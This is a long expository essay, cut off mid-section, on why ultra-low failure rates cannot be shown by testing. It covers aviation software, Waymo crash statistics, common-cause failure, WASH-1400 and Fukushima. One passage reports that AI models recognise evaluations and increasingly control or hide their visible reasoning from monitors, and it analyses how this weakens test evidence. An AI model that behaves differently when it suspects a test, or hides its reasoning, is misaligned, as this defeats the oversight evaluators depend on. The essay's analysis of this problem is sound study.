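For some equipment, the required failure rate is so low that no test before use could confirm it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known example, the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Such a strict requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years, a system that just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

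By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined whether cleverer testing could get around this. They considered a flight computer that handles K inputs an hour and has a chance p of responding wrongly to each. Its chance of failing at least once in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt). They required a failure chance of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. A computer that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testing many copies at once divides the average wait for a failure by the number of copies.

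| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are optimistic, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such computers would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail in a ten-hour mission, while a system that acts once a day has very few. If testers could run and check each of the slower system's responses in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.32 years. For a system that acts once a month, it would be 16 days. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems often do more work per input, and that checking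 an answer can take longer than producing it. Still, the exception matters for equipment such as an emergency shutdown system, which may sit idle for months and then have to work once.

Predicting a program's reliability from its failures during testing can also take too long. In this approach, engineers fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve to the final program, using formulas called reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The flight requirement, at ten inputs a second, allows about three failures per thousand trillion inputs. If the failure rate kept falling at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that requirement. But the 23rd would cause failures so rarely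 that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

This calculation assumes that the curve holds far beyond the data and that every fix works. Even with these generous assumptions, the model doesn't save much time, because engineers can't fix a bug until they have seen it.

### Diminishing returns and prior belief

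Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the test records of a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. The testers had done nearly 12 times as much testing to make the program less than four times as reliable.

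Frequent bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it removes a smaller part of the remaining risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked what someone should believe after a period with no failures. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose the tester begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). When t equals T, that probability is one half, so a failure-free run of any length gives only an even chance of another run as long.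 The same starting assumption gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/T, which agrees with the rule of three.

A tester could reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but has time for only 1,000 hours of testing. They calculated that the tester could reach 50% after 1,000 hours without a failure by starting at 45.8%, so the test would add only 4.2 percentage points.

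A natural source for that belief is the developers' record. If a team's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n earlier projects, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next system still has a one-in-12 chance of falling short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody has confirmed the ten successes, which would have taken an enormous amount of running time for each system.

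Mathematical proof is a more promising source of confidence. A proof gives reason to think that a program has no faults of a certain kind, whereas testing can only lower the estimated failure rate gradually. If engineers are 90% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, they can put the probability of a million safe hours at 90% or more before any testing, but they have to justify the 90%. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Later studies of bugs in verified software supplied a few figures, but not enough to settle on a rate.

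Testing gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which is easily mistaken for an estimate of the true rate. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that people often put the lowest rate that realistic testing can demonstrate at about one failure per 10,000 to 100,000 hours. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, the world would have about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year. There were actually about 40 a year from all causes, so the software was far more reliable than testing had been able to show.

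Bishop therefore suggests counting the failures a fault can cause before engineers remove it. Suppose the software has one dangerous fault, each failure gives engineers a 10% chance of finding and fixing it, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected total over the life of the whole fleet is then ten failures and 0.01 accidents, regardless of the failure rate, provided the fleet is grounded during each attempted repair. The calculation requires knowing roughly how many dangerous faults there are. Bishop acknowledges that the approach also puts more of the risk on the first passengers.

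### Tests that are not independent

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, and they often aren't. A self-driving car that misreads roads in heavy rain may make several mistakes in a row, then none during months of dry weather. A thousand hours on one dry road can therefore count as little more evidence than a single trial.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what a cautious tester should conclude when unsure whether the trials are independent. They found that a flawless test can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few failures. A long run of successes may mean that the system rarely fails, or that successes come in long streaks and the tester has seen only one of them. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely.

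They also found that testers who start with too little confidence in the system should not run the tests, because good results will eventually lower that confidence instead of raising it. In other cases, assuming independence did no harm. Testers therefore need to look for reasons failures might cluster before they divide three by the number of trials.

Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that their 1993 paper had not set a numerical limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though readers often thought it had. They said it would be absurd to apply one limit to every system. A nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control runs on huge networks of interacting computers. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests practical, so the number of trials mattered less than before. The main doubts were now whether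 the simulation and the program that checked the answers were correct.

Littlewood and Strigini thought some requirements were out of reach. A reactor planned for Britain needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands. That was 100 times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier, and methods of checking had not kept pace. Some engineers concluded that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Others used the same difficulty to defend certifying aircraft software by how carefully it was written, without a figure for its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions, because choosing between methods of certification means judging which one makes accidents less likely. I think a regulator learns more from an honestly calculated low level of confidence than from a certificate that gives no number.

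### What 271 million driverless miles can support

Self-driving cars combine many of these problems and also show how much a record of real use can prove. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling rides to the public.

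A decade later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has covered almost that distance, mostly by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. By then it had about 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), far more than the 100 that Kalra and Paddock had imagined.

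The record does not pass their test because it includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car. The crash is little evidence of how well the Waymo was driving, but the death still counts in this comparison because the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the distance needed from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a crude benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

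For less severe crashes, which are more common, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure compares about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Even with so few crashes, the true rate is unlikely to be more than about 15% of the human rate, at 95% confidence.

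The results for single cities show why the mileage matters as much as the percentage. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35. That is higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the result does not yet show that Waymo avoids serious crashes better than human drivers do in Atlanta. In an earlier update, Waymo reported a statistically significant reduction in ordinary injury crashes there after 5.4 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes.

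These are the company's own figures, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Companies must report minor scrapes that human drivers usually don't, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and counted only the 22% they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes. None of the crashes was fatal, but 50 million miles without a death rules out only death rates above about six per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the national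 average.

Critics point out that about half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also down by 82%. Other critics, cited by Infobae, say that new cars with expensive sensors would compare well with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. An insurance study that Waymo took part in compared Waymo's cars with recent models and still found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Neither objection seems large enough to account for the results.

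The evidence applies mainly to the cars and roads that produced it. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and in May 2026 the company paused its motorway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The comparison also combines many versions of the software, so if a recent update made the cars worse, millions of good miles from earlier versions could obscure the change for a while. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a car safe, since the human average includes drunk and reckless drivers.

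### When the test differs from real use

More miles on city streets would not show how the cars cope with motorway construction sites. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, calls this kind of difficulty the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, but the possible differences are endless, and testers have no rigorous way to know which of them matter. This does little harm for most products, because a rough resemblance is enough to show that they usually work. The problem is much more serious when the claim is that something fails once in a billion hours, because a rare condition missing from the test could cause more failures than all the conditions the test included.

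Jet engines have to survive collisions with birds, and their makers test this by firing dead birds from a gas-powered gun into a running engine. Somebody has to decide how heavy the birds should be, how many to fire, how fast, and at which part of the engine. *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), an earlier study by Downer, describes how experts disagreed over such choices, including whether an artificial bird could stand in for a real one. Every choice rests on a judgement about the birds that aircraft will meet. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 leaving New York flew into a flock of Canada geese. Each engine took in at least two birds of about eight pounds, well beyond what the certification tests required, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The pilots landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived.

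The engines had passed their tests, and repeating those tests a thousand times would not have revealed the problem. Regulators could require tests with heavier birds, but they would still have to choose a weight, and stronger engines are heavier and burn more fuel.

An engine responds to a test bird as it would to a wild one of the same size and speed, but an AI model may behave differently because it has recognised the test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which found more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. This makes good test results harder to interpret, though it does not mean the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

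If a model recognised 99% of tests and always behaved well in those, only one test in 100 would provide any information about how often it misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on misbehaviour in real use would be 10%, the same as after 30 ordinary tests, instead of 0.1%. If the model recognised every test, testing would provide no information about its behaviour in real use.

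Testers therefore want to know how often a model recognises a test. They can look for signs of this in the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Testers can also make their tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of actual use, and watch how models behave after release. Both help more than repeating a test that the model can recognise.

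### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, introduced the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. His main example was whether very low doses of radiation cause genetic mutations. Experiments suggested that a dose of about 30 rem (an older unit of radiation dose) would double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 0.15 rem would raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that detecting this increase with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice. At 60% confidence, it would still take 195 million.

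The numbers are so large because mice have mutations even without radiation. In the rule of three, a single failure is informative because the tester hopes to see none. A researcher studying low doses must instead distinguish a slightly higher rate from the normal one, and the number of animals needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Halving the dose would quadruple the number of mice, while a dose ten times as high would need only about 80 million. Researchers therefore usually give animals high doses and extrapolate downwards, but they cannot confirm by experiment that the effect stays proportional at doses too low to test.

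Weinberg's boundary is less fixed than the word "trans-scientific" suggests, because it depends on the method. Geneticists at the time looked for mutations in a handful of genes. Sequencing a mouse's whole genome reveals far more mutations per animal, so an experiment today would need far fewer mice. Some trans-scientific questions are therefore only impractical to answer for now, as Littlewood and Strigini found with tests that faster computers later made feasible.

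Weinberg also applied the idea to reactor accidents. Directly measuring the chance of a very rare accident would require building something like 1,000 reactors, running them for 10,000 years and counting the accidents. Nobody can do this, so engineers estimate the probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which fail often enough to measure.

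## Working out the safety of a whole from its parts

An estimate built from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts also depends on how often those parts fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each fails alone.

### Multiplying small chances

Redundancy means giving a system spare parts that take over when one fails. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann was trying to build computers from unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer, which could make the whole more reliable than any of its parts.

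As Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option*, redundancy also lets engineers claim far more reliability than they can test. Suppose a system has two parts, either of which can do the job alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, so that one part's failure does not change the other's chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the figure for each part, but about 300 million to support the figure for the whole system.

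If 1% of the first part's failures come from something that also disables the second, such as a flood, both parts fail together about once in a million periods. That is about 100 times the rate found by multiplying their separate failure rates. Even if only 0.1% of the first part's failures had a shared cause, both would fail together at about ten times the multiplied rate.

If each of two parts fails with probability p, and a small fraction b of those failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing both is roughly bp + p². Making each part ten times more reliable divides p² by 100 but bp only by ten. Adding a third part with the same weakness reduces the independent term from p² to p³ but leaves the shared term unchanged. With p at one in 10,000 and b at 1%, the independent term falls to one in a trillion, while the shared term stays at one in a million. Engineers call the failure of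 several supposedly independent parts for one reason a common-cause failure. It usually accounts for most of the remaining risk in a highly redundant system.

### Causes that parts share

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because volcanic ash clogged them. The industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash, and it landed safely in Jakarta.

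Downer describes several other shared causes. In 1989 an engine exploded on a United Airlines DC-10, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down too, and the rocket broke up. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same mechanics serviced all three engines and left the oil seals off each one.

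Engineers try to prevent such failures by keeping backup parts far apart and making them work differently. For instance, an aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, because a fault in one method is unlikely to affect the others. This helps, but nobody can say precisely how much without observing how often the parts fail together. That takes as long as the test of the whole system that engineers were trying to avoid.

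Backup parts can also add new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, but whose engines each fail on one flight in ten. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of an explosion is about 2% and the chance that both stop without exploding is 0.8%, for a total of 2.8%. With four engines, the aircraft almost never loses all its power, but the chance of an explosion rises to 3.9%, so it is more dangerous overall. Boeing used the same reasoning, with much smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

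A person or an automatic system also has to notice a failure and respond correctly. In 1989 one engine failed on a British Midland Boeing 737, and the pilots shut down the working one by mistake. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England.

### Programs written separately

An identical copy of a program does not protect against the program's own bugs, as the Ariane 5 failure showed. Some engineers therefore use N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output.

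Butler and Finelli calculated how reliable three such programs could be together if each gave a wrong answer to one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶) and received one input a second. The vote goes wrong only when at least two programs fail on the same input. If failures are independent, the probability is about 3p², or three in a trillion, per input. The system's chance of failure over an hour, or 3,600 inputs, is then about 1 in 100 million.

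Without the assumption of independence, the chance that the same three programs fail as a system could be anywhere from zero, if no two ever fail together, to about 1 in 200 per hour. A wrong vote takes two failures, so the maximum is half the sum of the three programs' failure rates. Almost all of the claimed reliability therefore comes from assuming independence rather than from measurements.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities, working separately, to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several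 million tests.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates implied only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

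Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these points, so the likelier explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and separate teams get the same parts wrong.

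The experiment used one small program, and supporters of N-version programming replied that stricter development methods would keep failures independent. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might provide less reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Using different languages and different companies' agents did not prevent these shared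 failures.

Voting still helped: the average single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so outvoting that program accounted for much of the gain. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

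A broader comparison found similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models solve 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that improvement.

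Such experiments can refute independence, but they cannot establish it for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, a group of three would fail about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in ten million hours, over 300 times as often. After a century of testing, there would still be a 92% chance that the testers had seen no joint failure, and they might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Experimenters can see joint failures only in programs that fail fairly often, and there is no guarantee that far more reliable programs behave the same way.

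### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem on a larger scale, since a reactor has thousands of parts. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small failures and estimating the probability of each. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, the company could not make this method work, partly because its engineers did not know the statistics and its statisticians were unfamiliar with the reactors.

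In 1965 a government contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between one in 100 million and one in 10^16 per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials realised that the contractor had not dealt properly with causes that could make several parts fail together, and they did not publish the report that the estimate was meant to improve.

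The first full calculation was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the team of more than 50 people. Their method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, combines two kinds of diagram.

An event tree begins with a problem, such as a cooling water leak, and follows what could happen next, including whether the emergency pumps start and whether the building around the reactor holds. Each path through the tree leads to an outcome, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the chance of that outcome. A fault tree starts with a single failure and works backwards to its possible causes. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains, emergency pumps might fail because of a faulty switch, a loss of power or a stuck valve. The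 fault tree gives the probability of that failure, which is then used in the event tree.

Suppose each of those three faults has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping a pump. Any one of them is enough, so the analyst adds the chances and gets a failure chance of about 3 in 1,000. If the reactor has two pumps and needs only one, both must fail, so the analyst multiplies their failure chances and gets about 9 in a million. If a leak happens once in 1,000 years, this sequence would damage the core about once in 110 million years.

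If both pumps draw on the same power supply, however, a loss of power stops them both. The chance of losing both pumps is then just over 1 in 1,000, and core damage follows about once in a million years. A fault tree can handle this shared cause well because it shows the same power supply under both pumps, but the calculation misses any shared cause that nobody included in the tree.

### The dispute over WASH-1400

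WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the government's Atomic Energy Commission, presented the early results to Congress in 1974 and compared a major accident to drawing four of a kind twice in poker. Critics objected that anyone can calculate poker odds exactly, while the reactor estimates were very uncertain.

The NRC then asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. The data were sparse, some of the statistics were wrong, and nobody knew how to quantify common-cause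 failures.

Lewis and colleagues' clearest example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. Each rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion times. If one failure in 100 affected them all, they would fail together once in a million times. Rasmussen's team had no good way to choose between these figures, so it took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred to state an upper and a lower bound and carry both through the rest of the calculation.

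They also questioned the study's treatment of fire as a minor risk. In March 1975, months before the final version appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety systems at once. Builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables of backup systems apart. The operators kept the reactor cool partly with a pump meant for another purpose.

Most of the calculations left out this kind of human improvisation, which made the estimated risk too high. The study also had errors in the other direction, so the reviewers could not say whether its total was too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed with Lewis that the stated uncertainty was much too small.

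In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most people had read. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. WASH-1400 had warned that small losses of coolant like this one mattered more than engineers had thought. After the accident, regulators took much more interest in the method.

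### Fukushima's backup generators

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, whose owner had prepared for a wave of about six metres. Only one of the 13 generators could still supply power. It kept two reactors cool, while the cores of three others melted.

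If each generator had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing 12 of the 13 would be about 1 in 10^23. But a comparable tsunami had struck that coast in 869, which suggests that such waves come perhaps once in 1,000 years. The number of generators made almost no difference to this risk, because one wave could flood most of them or the switchboards they needed.

The generator that kept working was cooled by air, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Two other air-cooled generators also survived but were useless because their switchboards had flooded. The engineers had made the generators different from one another but left them with a shared weakness in their switchboards.

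Long before the Fukushima accident, WASH-1400 had identified a complete loss of power as one of the important routes to a meltdown, and in 1978 Lewis and colleagues listed tsunamis among the events that could disable several systems at once. They thought the best protection was to prepare directly for each listed event, without waiting for agreement on its probability. Generators placed higher up or watertight rooms would have helped at Fukushima whether such a tsunami came once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000.

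### Predicted and observed meltdowns

A probability per reactor per year can sound misleadingly reassuring. The Union of Concerned Scientists converts a risk of 0.000038 into one accident every 26,316 years for a single reactor. Across the world's roughly 400 power reactors, the same risk would mean an accident about every 66 years.

The world's power reactors have now run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, so the WASH-1400 estimate implies about one meltdown so far. Meltdowns have occurred in three accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Five reactors melted in total, but a single tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima, so three is the better count for a test that assumes independent events. If the expected number is one, the chance of three or more is about 8%, which is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low. Counting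 all five reactors would give a chance of only 0.4% and overstate the evidence against the estimate.

The result also depends on which reactors and accidents are counted. WASH-1400 covered American reactors, which differ greatly from the one at Chernobyl. The United States has had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one by now was about 22%, so the American record is weak evidence for or against it. Some critics add the partial meltdowns of early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, which raises the rate. Defenders of nuclear power reply that operators made changes after each accident, so the historical rate overstates today's risk. That is plausible, but there have been too few accidents to measure the improvement.

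Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about one in 2,300 and one in 32,000 reactor-years. According to Bartel, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, has said that the frequencies in WASH-1400 turned out more or less right. The accident record is consistent with that view but cannot confirm it. Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied in design for experience ever to test such predictions properly. This seems right for any particular modern design.

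### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought calculations of this kind missed something more basic than shared causes of failure. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in some technologies, however good the parts and the people are.

Perrow's theory concerns technologies that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In a system with complex interaction, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly and leave little time or slack for anyone to step in. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so most mistakes can wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators usually understand what is going wrong. A nuclear plant has both features. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they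 result from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example. The pumps in one cooling circuit stopped, and their backups delivered no water. A relief valve opened and then stuck, while the control panel showed it as closed. Each fault was minor, but together they misled the operators, who switched off pumps that the core needed. Backup parts and alarms can add to the danger, since each one creates new interactions. Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to think for themselves, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and he doubted that an organisation could have both.

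Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They used the term "high reliability organizations" for these groups, which run complex, tightly coupled operations with very few disasters. Their people train constantly, report small errors and check one another's work. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe. The crew can therefore switch between central control and local freedom as needed.

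But the Berkeley researchers had chosen organisations with good records, so their studies could not show how many others did the same things and had accidents anyway. Carrier crews also get practice by landing aircraft every day, while no reactor crew can practise on a real meltdown. Perrow's theory has the weakness of being hard to refute, because a long period without accidents can be put down to luck, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed.

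The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, which seems to support the Berkeley researchers. But Sagan found a series of close calls, including false alarms produced by the warning and backup systems, as Perrow would have expected. These close calls are imperfect evidence for Perrow's theory, because something also stopped the disaster in each one.

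To get better evidence, researchers would have to rate complexity and coupling by fixed rules before any accident, then follow many organisations for years. If plants with the same technology had very different accident rates depending on how people ran them, the Berkeley researchers would be largely right. If even the best-run organisations had more accidents where the technology was more complex and tightly coupled, that would support Perrow. Both could be true, since good management may make accidents much rarer without eliminating them. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled but crash very rarely, which is already hard to reconcile with any strong version of Perrow's theory.

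### Ranking weaknesses and comparing designs

Even a calculation that gives an unreliable total can show engineers what to fix. In one of the two reactors that Rasmussen's team studied, a problem with a type of valve contributed most to the risk of a meltdown, and by 1978 operators had dealt with it in the reactors concerned. For the other reactor, the team found that an automatic switch for certain pumps cut the calculated chance of one kind of meltdown by a factor of ten. That is a good reason to install the switch even if the probabilities with and without it are both wrong. WASH-1400 also showed that the sudden break of a very large pipe, which had dominated safety planning, mattered less than small leaks and human error.

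Comparisons are more trustworthy than totals because the same errors often affect both sides. In the two-pump example, sharing a power supply made the loss of both pumps about 110 times as likely. Suppose every fault is three times as common as the analyst believed. With separate supplies, the true chance of losing both pumps is then nine times the analyst's figure. Sharing a supply still makes that loss about 37 times as likely, so separate supplies remain clearly better.

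NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of WASH-1400, notes that fault trees were good at revealing unexpected weaknesses but gave realistic odds only when analysts had enough data and imagination. Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are poor, analysts should still use the method to map how accidents could unfold, but state the limits of their knowledge instead of forcing a numerical estimate.

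A comparison can still mislead if the analyst leaves out something that affects one design more than the other. Someone who never thought of tsunamis would give the same safety rating to a plant with generators in the basement and one with generators on a hill.

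## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

A safety calculation can go wrong in other ways than leaving out a danger such as a tsunami. A calculated risk is reliable only if the calculation is sound, and when that risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can matter more than the risk itself.

### Two calculations about bombs

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If this energy made the surrounding air hot enough to react too, the reaction could spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists summarised the calculations. According to the calculations, hot air would always lose more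 energy as radiation than the reactions would add.

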